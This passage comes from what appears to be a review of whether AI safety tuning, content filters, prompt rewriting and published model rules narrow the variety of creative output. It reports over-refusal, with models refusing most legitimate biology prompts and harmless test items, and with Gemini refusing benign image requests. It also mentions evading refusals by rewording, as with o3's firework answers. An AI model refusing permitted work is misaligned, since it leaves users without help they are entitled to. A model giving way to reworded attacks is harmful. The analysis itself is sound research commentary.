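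Biology is still a problem area. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes biology prompts designed as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 refused a slightly smaller share of the borderline prompts (51.9 percent), which suggests that it was reacting to something other than risk.

High refusal rates like these can come from something other than safety tuning. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 returned only six answers on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, while three other models refused nothing. Each refusal was a blocked response with no text. On another medical test, 39 of the 305 blocked responses contained substantial clinical reasoning, so in those cases the model had been answering when something else stopped it.

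In October 2026, *GlobeBench*, a test of how well models simulate environments in text, recorded refusals on 64 percent of its items for Claude Opus 5 and 41 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Only four of the twenty models tested, all of them Claude models, refused any items, which suggests, but does not prove, that the items were harmless.

A blocked request produces no variety, whatever stopped it. But a block by a separate classifier is evidence about the filter, not about how safety examples changed the model's weights, so it does not help determine whether safety tuning causes mode collapse.

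### Safe-completion training

Refusal training teaches a model to make a yes-or-no decision about the prompt. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI replaced it for GPT-5 with training that judges the answer. They had noticed that refusals depended on wording. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework charge when the question sounded like an engineering problem, but refused a slightly reworded request for the same details.

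In the SFT stage, the new method teaches the model to choose among three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general where details would be dangerous, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety and another its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two:

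r = h · s

Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, and a useful general explanation might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. This reward encourages the model to say as much as it safely can. Helpfulness includes indirect help, so a refusal with good alternatives can also score well.

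OpenAI tested this on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the style of their safety training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and an automated grader scored the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. The version trained on safe completions scored more than a point higher on malicious prompts, and slightly but significantly higher on harmless and ambiguous ones. It was also safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe on the others, though slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illegal acts.

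Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90 percent of the new version's answers safe, against 87 percent of the old version's, and rated a third fewer clearly unsafe. They found the new version more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

This is strong evidence that safety does not require a stock refusal. Yuan and colleagues measured only safety and helpfulness, so it is unknown whether the change also made the model's output more varied. Answers to sensitive questions should differ more from one prompt to another once they have to address what the user asked. But the method still trains a model towards the highest reward, so the model could settle on a new routine, such as a caution followed by three alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes the more conservative approach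 of changing only how the model refuses, not whether it does, by steering it towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Villains

If safety tuning removes particular voices, it should weaken fictional villains more than heroes. Professional writers made a similar complaint in *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022) after using a tool built on LaMDA, a Google model fine-tuned on conversations labelled safe and sensible. One participant said that good writing is "transgressive", and that a good writing partner is too.

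Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters from existing stories, 200 from each of four moral levels assigned by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every chatbot received a character's profile, a scene, and an instruction to play the part as an expert actor. Another language model then looked for places where the performance contradicted the character and rated the severity of each from 1 to 5. The score started at 5, fell by half the total severity plus a tenth of the highest single severity, and rose by 0.15 for each turn of dialogue.

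| Moral level | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | | 3.14 |
| Egoists | | 2.71 |
| Villains | Joffrey Baratheon in *A Song of Ice and Fire* | 2.62 |

Scores fell most sharply, by 0.43 points, between flawed heroes and egoists, and dropped little further for malicious characters. The pattern held for both first-person and third-person prompts, and letting models reason before they answered did not help.

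For a scene in which two immortal schemers confront each other outside a tower, Zhipu's GLM-4.6 wrote a tense contest of hints and provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 had the pair insult and threaten each other, so they lost the cunning that defined them. Yi and colleagues say models often replace manipulation with open aggression in this way. If so, different villains would become more alike, but the study scored each performance separately and did not measure variety.

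The results for individual traits are less clear than Yi and colleagues suggest. They report that models did worst with villains who were hypocritical (an average penalty of 3.55), deceitful (3.54) or selfish (3.52), and explain this by a conflict with training for honesty and helpfulness. But their figures also show a penalty of 3.74 for loyal villains and 3.51 for ambitious ones, both higher than for manipulative (3.39) or cruel ones (3.33). Only 23 of the villains were loyal, so that average is uncertain. But loyalty doesn't conflict with safety training, and even among moral paragons it had a higher penalty than bravery or kindness. Part of the difficulty may be that some traits are hard to portray.

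Among the 18 strong chatbots that Yi and colleagues ranked, general ability does not explain which ones play villains well. They compared the models' villain scores with ratings from Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. The correlation between the two is close to zero. GLM-4.6 ranked first for villains but tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning ranked fourteenth for villains but first on Arena. However, the comparison covers only a narrow range of ability. The gap between the highest and lowest Arena scores implies that the top model would win only about 60 percent of votes against the bottom one.

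Yi and colleagues also argue that heavily safety-tuned models lose the most, citing the Claude models' low villain rankings. A low ranking could also reflect weak role-play in general. The drop in score from flawed heroes to egoists is more informative. It was close to the average of 0.43 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48) and Claude Opus 4.1 (0.45), and larger for Qwen3-Max (0.65) and Grok 4 (0.56).

The study is therefore consistent with the claim that safety tuning removes particular voices, but it does not establish the cause. Villains may be harder for anyone to write, since a convincing manipulator has to hide his aims from the other characters while keeping them clear to the reader. They also made up only 2.6 percent of the collection from which the researchers drew their characters, and models may have seen fewer of them in training. The grader was a language model, so its biases about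 how villains behave could have affected the scores. Yi and colleagues tested only finished chatbots. Giving the same scenes to a model without safety tuning would show how much of the drop remains.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that adds or removes only the safety data and measures variety on harmless creative work. OpenAI's two safe-completion models came close because they differed only in their safety training, but both had some.

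OpenAI has also built a model that would be useful for this comparison. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, made by filtering safety-related requests and refusals out of the post-training data. The developers then trained it to answer every request, so comparing it with ordinary GPT-4o would not perfectly isolate the effect of the safety data. They used it to study how narrow training on bad advice spreads to other behaviour, and did not measure the variety of its output.

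A controlled experiment would train four versions of one base model. Two would get only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one with safety examples and one without. The other two would get both SFT and preference training, again with and without safety examples. Ordinary examples would replace any safety examples left out, so that leaving them out did not reduce the amount of training. This would show whether safety examples narrow a model's output by themselves, only in combination with preference training, or not at all. Each version would need several training runs, because repeating the same training can change the model's most common answer.

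Two further comparisons would make the result more useful. The first would vary the share of safety examples, as Friedrich and colleagues did with unsafe pictures, to show whether a small share has the full effect. The second would replace stock refusals with answers written for each request. If variety on harmless prompts then recovered, the uniform wording of refusals would be the cause, and developers could change it without making the model less safe.

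The prompts should include subjects unrelated to any safety rule, such as autumn, and harmless fiction about crime, cruelty and deceit. Refusals would have to be counted separately from the stories. Suppose a model writes 16 different stories before safety training, but 12 different stories and 4 identical refusals afterwards. Its effective number of outputs falls from 16 to about 11, even though its stories are as different from one another as before.

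### Sameness as a safety requirement and as a hazard

Even if safety tuning narrows a model, some people would consider that acceptable. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that whether variation is good or bad depends on the task. People value varied answers in creative work, but for safety they want a model to follow the same rules however a request is worded, and they count any departure from safe behaviour as a failure.

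The case for predictability is strongest against a persistent attacker, who needs only one success, so rare outputs matter most. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9 percent of the time and attempts are independent, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Predictable models are also easier to test, because a sample of their answers is a better guide to what they will do for the next user. However, a novelist wants to see more of the rare outputs that predictability reduces.

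Rios-Sialer argues the opposite, that homogeneity is itself a safety problem. In his account, generative models amplify whatever dominates their training data, and alignment then makes their output more uniform, often in ways developers did not intend. Minorities are harmed most directly because their lives are rarer in the data. He also argues that losing unusual cases harms everyone, because a system's safety often depends on rare events, as with self-driving cars. Over time, he writes, people who rely on such models could find it harder to imagine alternatives, which would weaken human influence over culture.

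His evidence is much narrower than that argument. He had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse and found that the nurse was usually a woman in a heterosexual relationship. When he started the story with "his partner", the model still sometimes made the nurse female. The default is striking, but the experiment included no base model, so it may have come from the original training data. His warnings about knowledge and culture depend on many people using similar models for a long time, which a few hundred stories from one model can't test. He acknowledges that researchers have hardly studied how to make AI safe without making it uniform.

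The two positions often concern different parts of the same answer, so they conflict less than they seem to. Dhingra gives the example of someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. A good model should never recommend a dangerous dose to any user, but it should mention a range of treatments, including medicines and therapy. Similarly, a poisoner in a thriller can be charming, petty or remorseful without the text containing a usable recipe. A rule against such recipes should exclude only the recipe, but refusal training is not that precise.

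## Filters, prompt rewriting and written rules in released products

A released chatbot or image generator combines a trained model with other software that checks what the user typed, sometimes rewords it, and checks the result before anyone sees it. Companies can change these layers without retraining the model, and they use them to catch what safety tuning misses. The layers also block or alter a good deal of harmless work. Some companies also publish written rules for what the model should and should not produce.

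### The path of a request

DALL·E 3, the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2023 and has since replaced, is a well-documented example. Suppose a user asked for a picture of a tired nurse on a night bus. ChatGPT could refuse the request, and a classifier and word blocklists also checked the text. If the request passed, ChatGPT rewrote it as a longer description, and DALL·E 3 generated a picture from that description. Another classifier then checked the picture. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, when this classifier flagged a picture as too sexual, the software ran the generator again and steered it away from such content. The user might get a tamer picture without knowing that it had replaced an earlier one.

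These stages affect the output distribution in different ways. A prompt check blocks every result a request could have produced, including harmless ones. An output check blocks individual results. If it makes no mistakes and the software generates another picture from the same prompt after each block, the check removes forbidden pictures without changing the relative odds of the permitted ones. Steering the second attempt, as OpenAI did, can change those odds. Rewriting the prompt replaces the whole distribution with the one for the new prompt.

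### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose a writing product receives a million story requests and 1 percent of them break its rules. Its filter catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It therefore blocks 9,500 violations and 19,800 legitimate requests, so about two thirds of the requests it blocks are legitimate. The same arithmetic applies to filters on training data, but in a released product each wrongly blocked request interrupts a user's work.

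A 2 percent error rate may also matter more to a novelist than to the company. Someone who sends 100 legitimate requests has an 87 percent chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. In practice, errors cluster by subject, as they do when developers filter training data, so a thriller writer may have many requests blocked while someone writing about gardens has very few.

Many products use more than one check, and their combined effect depends heavily on how the company combines them. The table shows results for two checks with the error rates above, assuming their errors are independent.

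| Arrangement | Violations blocked, out of 10,000 | Legitimate requests blocked, out of 990,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 9,500 | 19,800 |
| Block if either check objects | 9,975 | 39,204 |
| Block only if both object | 9,025 | 396 |

If either check can block a request on its own, the second check stops another 475 violations but wrongly blocks about 41 legitimate requests for each one. Requiring both to agree lets through 475 more violations than a single check but nearly eliminates the wrong blocks. Real classifiers often learn from similar examples and share many of their mistakes, so a second check would usually change the results less than this under either rule.

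A better classifier can avoid part of the trade-off. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for finding abuse images. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that OpenAI's early internal tests suggested the tool could cut the number of images needing review by 48 percent while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse, which restates the same result, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52 flags instead of 100 nearly doubles their share. The tool also ranks images for human reviewers, who can correct a false alarm before it harms anyone.

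### AI Dungeon

In the text game AI Dungeon, the player types an action and a language model continues the story. Its developer, Latitude, used OpenAI's GPT-3 for the more capable version. In April 2021, Latitude introduced a filter against sexual content involving minors. Tom Simonite reported in Wired that OpenAI had found through monitoring that players were generating such stories, and had asked Latitude to act immediately.

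Players objected mainly to the filter's mistakes and to the loss of privacy. Wired reported complaints that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set off a warning. If so, the filter probably matched an age and a few nearby words, regardless of what the age described. Latitude also said that its staff might read flagged stories, including private ones. Many players found this worse than the blocks, because a false alarm could now expose a private story to a stranger.

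The player and the program take turns writing the story, which makes it harder to assign blame for a flagged passage. The filter may warn the player about something the model wrote. Latitude does not seem to have published an error rate, and most complaints come from people the filter stopped. The episode is better evidence of what kind of mistake such a filter makes than of how often it makes one.

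Latitude was partly enforcing a supplier's rules, and other small companies are in the same position. Scene One, which makes a writing app, warns in its *Content Filter Policy for AI Writing Assistant* that its AI supplier checks users' input and stories for sexual or violent material. The definition of unacceptable content changes and is outside Scene One's control, and the supplier could end the company's access for ignoring the rules. Scene One expects the policy to affect mainly romance and erotica writers, and only in certain scenes. Writers who switch apps to avoid a filter may face the same one if both apps use the same supplier.

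### Prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3

OpenAI had a technical reason for rewriting prompts. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023) explains that OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 mostly on detailed captions written by another model. A generator trained this way works best with long descriptions, but most users type short ones. ChatGPT therefore added details. For the nurse on the night bus, it might add rain on the window, fluorescent light and a coat over her uniform.

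OpenAI also used rewriting to enforce its policies. According to the system card, ChatGPT removed the names of public figures from prompts and described branded objects in generic terms. When a prompt left people's appearance open, ChatGPT could specify it. OpenAI had found that DALL·E 3 by default tended to show people who looked white, female and young, and the added descriptions were meant to produce a wider range. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning. Early versions added personal characteristics where they did not belong, sometimes to things that were not people.

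OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist and kept a blocklist of names. The styles remain in the model, and a user can still describe the brushwork and colours. But a name specifies a style far more precisely than most people could describe it, so the restriction makes part of the model's range difficult to reach.

Rewriting can increase variety in one respect while reducing it in others. Suppose that, without rewriting, a request for "a doctor" produces a man 90 percent of the time and a woman 10 percent, and that 40 percent of the pictures are photographs, 30 percent drawings, 20 percent paintings and 10 percent cartoons. The rewriter makes men and women equally common, but it also often specifies a photograph in warm light, which raises the share of photographs to 85 percent and lowers the other three to 5 percent each. If the doctor's sex and the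 medium vary independently, the effective numbers are as follows.

| | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of the doctor | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| Medium | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| Combinations of the two | 4.98 | 3.60 |

An audit that counted only men and women would find an improvement, even though the pictures had become less varied overall. These shares are invented. The system card does not report how rewriting affected the variety of styles, but a house style is plausible because the rewriter is a post-trained chatbot, and Jiang and colleagues found that such models keep repeating the same phrases.

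Prompt rewriting can also help users by making pictures more varied. When DALL·E 3 launched, ChatGPT often wrote several different descriptions for one request, and four pictures drawn from four descriptions can differ in more ways than four drawn from one. How much they differ depends largely on the language model writing the descriptions. Software developers who used DALL·E 3 directly received the rewritten prompt with the picture, so they could see what had changed. They could not switch off the rewriting, though OpenAI's documentation suggested wording that asked for the prompt to be used unchanged.

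### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people in February 2024. Google paused the feature about three weeks later, after users posted historically inaccurate images, including some that showed German soldiers of 1943 as Black or Asian. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

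Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users who ask for football players or a person walking a dog may not want everyone to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan said that users who ask for a specific kind of person, such as a white veterinarian with a dog, should get what they ask for. He did not specify whether the tuning involved training the model or rewriting prompts. Google resumed generating pictures of people later that year, using a newer image model.

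A rule that every picture should show a range of people constrains output by imposing roughly the same distribution on one attribute, whatever the prompt. Where the prompt leaves the attribute open, as with the person walking a dog, this increases variety. Where the subject settles the attribute, a good model should put nearly all its probability on one answer, and any variation is a mistake. Although the rule increases variety within each prompt, it makes pictures for different prompts more alike. A Viking crew and a medieval West African court, for example, would show the same mix of people.

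According to OpenAI's system card, ChatGPT was supposed to add descriptions only when the prompt left people's appearance open, a condition that would have prevented some of these errors. But the wording of a prompt doesn't always show whether appearance is open. "A pope of the fifteenth century" does not mention sex or ethnicity, but both are known from history. A rewriter has to account for that and also recognize when the user wants an invented history in which the pope is a woman.

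### Written rules on fiction, dark themes and sex

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026.

The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's most basic rules first, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that context can override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists three categories of disallowed content. Sexual content involving minors is prohibited without exception. Restricted content includes dangerous information and sensitive personal data. Sensitive content includes erotica and gore, which the model may produce only in suitable contexts,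 which can include fiction. The model may also transform user-supplied text containing restricted or sensitive material, so a novelist could have a gory chapter translated even where the model would not write a similar one unprompted.

OpenAI released an updated Model Spec on 29 October 2026, replacing the August version. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new text is organized around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the absolute prohibitions were unchanged and the document was similar in practice. The rules on erotica and gore have therefore probably survived, at least in substance.

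In October, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that the form of an answer should suit each user's language, culture and preferences. This change could matter more for variety than the rules on content. A single written style makes answers to different people more alike, so dropping it might make them more varied. The answers one person gets could still become more uniform as the model learns what that person likes. Mowshowitz objects that the cuts also removed material on curiosity and love of humanity, which he does not consider matters of style. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not fully reflect the new text, so any effect on output is still to come.

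Anthropic relies more on weighing considerations case by case. Its constitution lists creative work among the values Claude should weigh against possible harm, and it counts refusing to engage with fiction as a fault of an over-cautious model. If a writer wants a realistic crime, Claude should weigh what the detail adds to the story against the chance that someone will use it to cause harm. The constitution also compares Claude to an actor, who can play many parts without changing his own values. By that standard a convincing villain is good work, but several Claude models released before this constitution portrayed villains poorly in tests by Yi and colleagues.

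| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Prohibited in every context | Prohibited in every context |
| Erotica about adults | Allowed only in suitable contexts | Usage policy prohibits sexually explicit content |
| Violence and crime in fiction | Gore allowed in suitable contexts, dangerous information restricted | Weighed case by case |

Anthropic's ban on explicit sex comes from its usage policy, a set of terms for customers that is separate from its constitution. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, but it has the firmer rule on this subject. It wrote the constitution for general-access Claude models and acknowledges that some specialized models do not fully fit it.

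Google's published guidelines for Gemini list outputs to avoid, under headings such as child safety, dangerous activities, and violence and gore. Google says it aspires to have Gemini avoid these outputs, which is weaker than a guarantee.

### Adult content in ChatGPT

OpenAI loosened its written rules on sexual content well before it changed the product. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, told models not to produce erotica, but OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to allow it in age-appropriate settings, as Quartz reported at the time. The February 2025 version left sexual content involving minors as the only prohibited category. Eight months later, Wilkins noted in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* that users were still complaining about ChatGPT's restrictions.

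In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised erotica for verified adults in ChatGPT. The launch was first expected in December 2025, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. That month Altman told staff to concentrate on the main product, and the launch moved to the first quarter of 2026. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced software that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor, and some adults complained that it had misclassified them as teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

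The base-rate problem applies to users as well as requests. If 10 percent of accounts belonged to minors, and the software correctly identified 90 percent of them but misclassified 5 percent of adults as minors, a third of the accounts it restricted would belong to adults. OpenAI could restrict fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence before the software classified a user as a minor, but more minors would reach the adult mode.

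In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the mode again and then put it on hold indefinitely. A spokesperson said that other work was a higher priority for more users, and that the company still believed in treating adults like adults. Thubron adds in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that investors and some executives had been uneasy. Users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had recently caused a scandal by generating sexualized pictures of real people, some of them minors.

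ChatGPT's adult-content mode was still on hold in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotica. The Model Spec changes that Infobae described in October included no new policy on the subject. OpenAI has become stricter with younger users. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version without romantic language, which OpenAI began giving in August to every user it identifies as under 18.

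Separating users by age could in principle let companies exempt adults from rules written for children. So far, OpenAI has added restrictions for teenagers but has not lifted the ones adults wanted removed.

### Controls that users can set

Some products let users choose how much variety they want. Midjourney, an image generator that usually returns four pictures at a time, has three such settings. Its documentation describes them as follows.

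| Setting | Range | Default | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | 0 to 100 | 0 | The four pictures differ more from one another |
| Stylize | 0 to 1,000 | 100 | Midjourney's own aesthetic has more influence |
| Weird | 0 to 3,000 | 0 | The pictures become more unconventional |

Only chaos directly controls variety, meaning how much the outputs for one prompt differ from each other. Weird increases novelty by moving pictures away from what Midjourney usually makes, but four strange pictures can still resemble one another. Stylize controls the strength of the house style. According to the documentation, low values follow the prompt more closely, while high values look more artistic but match the prompt less. Guidance involves a similar trade-off. Someone who wants a wide choice of plain sketches might raise chaos and lower stylize, which a single creativity slider would not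 allow.

Midjourney does not explain how the settings work inside the model, and its documentation gives sample pictures instead of measurements. A researcher could test the settings by generating a few hundred pictures at each value, computing the Vendi score, and asking people to rate the pictures' quality. This could show whether high chaos produces more good ideas or mainly more failures.

Midjourney's default settings probably matter more than the ranges it allows, because many people never change them. By default, the chaos setting adds no variety and the house style is already active, so a user who dislikes the sameness has to know that these settings exist. Midjourney also offers personalization, which learns from a user's choices between pictures. This replaces the average rater's taste with one person's, so pictures may vary more between users but less for each user.

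User controls over variety cannot restore material that the model never learned, and they do not turn off the company's filters. Midjourney, for example, forbids adult content and gore at every setting. Keeping the filters separate makes it easy to give users control over variety, because how much four images of a castle differ rarely affects safety.

Chatbots give ordinary users fewer controls. Some developer interfaces include a temperature setting, but the ChatGPT app does not. Its users have to ask for variety in their prompts, and the result depends on how steerable the model remains.

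### Fixed rules and judgement by context

Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles, such as an instruction to choose the response that is least racist or sexist (Fortune, 2026). That instruction is reasonable for comparing two answers to a factual question, but it would favour the less convincing dialogue for a bigoted character. Anthropic now explains its reasons to the model so that Claude can apply broad principles to unforeseen situations, though the company concedes that specific rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable.

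Predictability matters a lot to writers. A novelist who knows that a product prohibits explicit sex can choose another one at the start. A product whose refusals depend on context may help her with eleven chapters and then refuse the twelfth. Fixed rules are also easier to audit. An outsider can submit 1,000 requests that plainly fall under a rule and count the failures, whereas testing a model's judgement requires people to agree first on the right answer to each request.

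Outsiders can still check products against their published principles. Shany observes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts of the constitution contain no clear-cut rules, but he credits it with definitions, worked examples, ranked priorities and a few hard constraints, which help people interpret Claude's decisions. Rules also need interpretation. Mowshowitz, who sees OpenAI's principles as rules of action and Anthropic's as a description of character, complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Phrases such as "suitable context" need difficult examples to clarify them.

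Relying on a model's judgement should cause fewer wrong blocks, because a model that reads the whole scene can tell that "eight years old" describes the laptop. OpenAI's safe-completion experiment supports this indirectly, since a model trained to judge its answers was more helpful without becoming less safe overall. However, judgement is less consistent. Two writers with the same plot may get different answers because one described it more bluntly, and someone with bad intentions can keep rewording a request until the model misjudges it.

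A clear rule does not guarantee predictable enforcement. The rule behind AI Dungeon's filter was very clear, but a crude detector applied it, so players could not tell which innocent sentences would set it off. Gemini had the opposite problem because it applied a sensible general aim to every request, when it needed to judge which requests left room for a range of people.

Fixed rules are better suited to the few kinds of content that are unacceptable in any context, provided that a model reads the surrounding story and confirms each flag before the product blocks anything. Judgement is the better default for dark themes in fiction, because most requests are legitimate and one mistake seldom does much damage. A company could measure how much consistency it gives up by submitting the same murder scene in fifty wordings and counting how often the answer changes.

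## Ways to restore variety without losing quality or safety

Users can get more varied output from a finished model by changing how the software samples tokens or by rewording the request. Developers can also train the model differently. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that anyone can change the sampling or prompt cheaply and with immediate effect, while training is slow, expensive and limited to developers. Prompting has recovered a good deal of variety in tests, mostly because asking for several answers at once discourages repetition. Training methods could make a model varied by default, but most of the evidence for them comes from small research models.

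### What a higher temperature adds

Raising the temperature to increase variety affects every token alike, but the idea of a story may depend on only a few. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, ordinary sampling changed the details but not the story. A model continued the words "Without a goodbye" three times, and each story began with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. In one she left a lipstick-stained mug on the nightstand, and in another the coffee machine was untouched.

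A high temperature can also produce nonsense before it produces new ideas. Suppose that at some point in a story, a model gives its most likely token a probability of 90 percent and nine other sensible tokens 1 percent each. It spreads the last 1 percent evenly over 10,000 tokens that make no sense there.

| Temperature | Favourite token | Nine other sensible tokens | Nonsensical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
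| 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 39.7% | 17.8% | 42.6% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 84.4% |

A temperature of 1.5 makes the sensible alternatives twice as likely, but it makes the nonsensical tokens together more than forty times as likely. Each nonsensical token is still very rare, but there are thousands of them.

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found distributions of roughly this shape in real models. They call the problem a failure of shape calibration: the model puts too much probability on a few valid tokens and spreads the rest over a long tail of valid and invalid ones. They had Olmo 3 7B Instruct generate random digits, a task where every valid sequence is known and all should be equally likely. Raising the temperature brought the valid sequences closer to equally likely, but it also moved more probability to invalid output. This trade-off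 worsened as the sequences lengthened from two digits to four.

They also prove a limit for a simplified model in which all valid tokens rank above invalid ones and probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If nearly all the output has to be valid, the ratio of the effective number of answers to the number of valid answers falls by at least about half at every point where more than one token is valid. After ten such points, the ratio is at most about a thousandth.

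The limit applies to the share of possible answers, so the number of answers can still be large. With ten valid tokens at each of ten positions, there are ten billion valid answers, and a thousandth of them would be ten million. The theorem explains why temperature cannot make a model use its whole range, but not why a model keeps returning to one plot, which requires a distribution much more concentrated than the limit implies.

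### How min-p works and why its benefits are disputed

Min-p sampling is meant to remove the nonsensical tail and keep the sensible alternatives by dropping every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely token's. In the example above, at a temperature of 2, each sensible alternative is about a tenth as likely as the favourite, and each nonsensical token is about a thousandth as likely. A min-p of 0.05 would keep the ten sensible tokens and drop all the others. The favourite would then have 51 percent of the probability, and the nine alternatives would share the rest.

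The cutoff keeps few tokens when the model is nearly certain of the next one, but when many tokens are about equally likely, it keeps most of them. Top-k sampling, by contrast, keeps the same number every time.

Min-p works perfectly in this example because every sensible token is more likely than every nonsensical one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether real models rank tokens that way, a property they call order calibration. At one point in a story by Qwen3.5-35B, they forced the model to use each candidate token in turn, then let it finish with its most likely continuation. Another language model judged whether the result was acceptable. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the ranking, so a strict cutoff lost many valid tokens and a loose one let in many invalid ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

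To measure how much this reduces variety, they built a filter that kept only tokens already judged valid. They applied it to the first two tokens of an answer, let the model continue normally, and compared the results with those of ordinary methods tuned to be as varied as possible while keeping at least 80 percent of the output valid.

| Method | Variety in meaning |
|---|---|
| Filter that knows which tokens are valid | 0.40 |
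| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-p | 0.25 |
| No filter | 0.25 |

The scores had standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15 across cases, so the ranking of the ordinary methods is uncertain. The filter also used information that no real sampler has. Still, better choices for just two tokens made the finished answers more varied, which suggests that the model could already write the alternatives and that the usual cutoffs excluded them.

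The case for min-p itself is weaker. In *Turning Up the Heat*, its developers, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), reported that it improved both quality and variety. Schaeffer and colleagues summarize an earlier reanalysis, also led by Schaeffer, of the human ratings the developers released. It found that the original analysis left out a third of the scores, relied on statistical tests that did not hold up, and misdescribed comments from raters, who had favoured an ordinary sampler more often than min-p. With all the scores included, min-p had no advantage in quality, variety or the balance between them. The developers then ran a second human evaluation with a different task and scoring guide, and the reanalysis found no advantage there either.

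Min-p had also done little to reduce the sameness that Jiang and colleagues found among chatbots, so they originally called for a solution in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampler with doubtful benefits is weak evidence about other methods. They add that Jiang and colleagues offered no evidence that changing the training would work better.

Zhang and colleagues report that raising the min-p setting from 0 to 0.1 increased the variety of poems and slightly lowered their quality. This is odd, because a higher setting removes more tokens and should make the output less varied. The effect may depend on details of their set-up, and it is not strong evidence for min-p.

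All these samplers can only select from the distribution that a particular prompt produces. Verbalized sampling changes the prompt to get a different distribution.

### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling means prompting a model for several answers and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues' standard version calls for five answers sampled at random from the full distribution. The user or the software then picks one, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities. Another version calls only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10, and lowering that limit generally makes the output more varied.

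Asking a model for several responses with their probabilities can restore variety. One proposed explanation is that a model with mode collapse gives the most typical response to any request. When asked for a joke, it gives one particular joke, but when asked for five jokes with probabilities, it gives a set of different jokes, which may resemble the spread the model learned before post-training.

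The model writes its stated probabilities as text, and nothing guarantees that they match its real ones. Zhang and colleagues checked them on one simple question, which asked for the names of US states. They compared the stated probabilities with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large collection of web text. For Claude Sonnet 4, the KL divergence between the two was 0.12, compared with 0.44 for a plain list that gives every state equal weight. The stated probabilities evidently reflect how often people mention each state, but that does not mean that the model can estimate how common a plot is. Zhang and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

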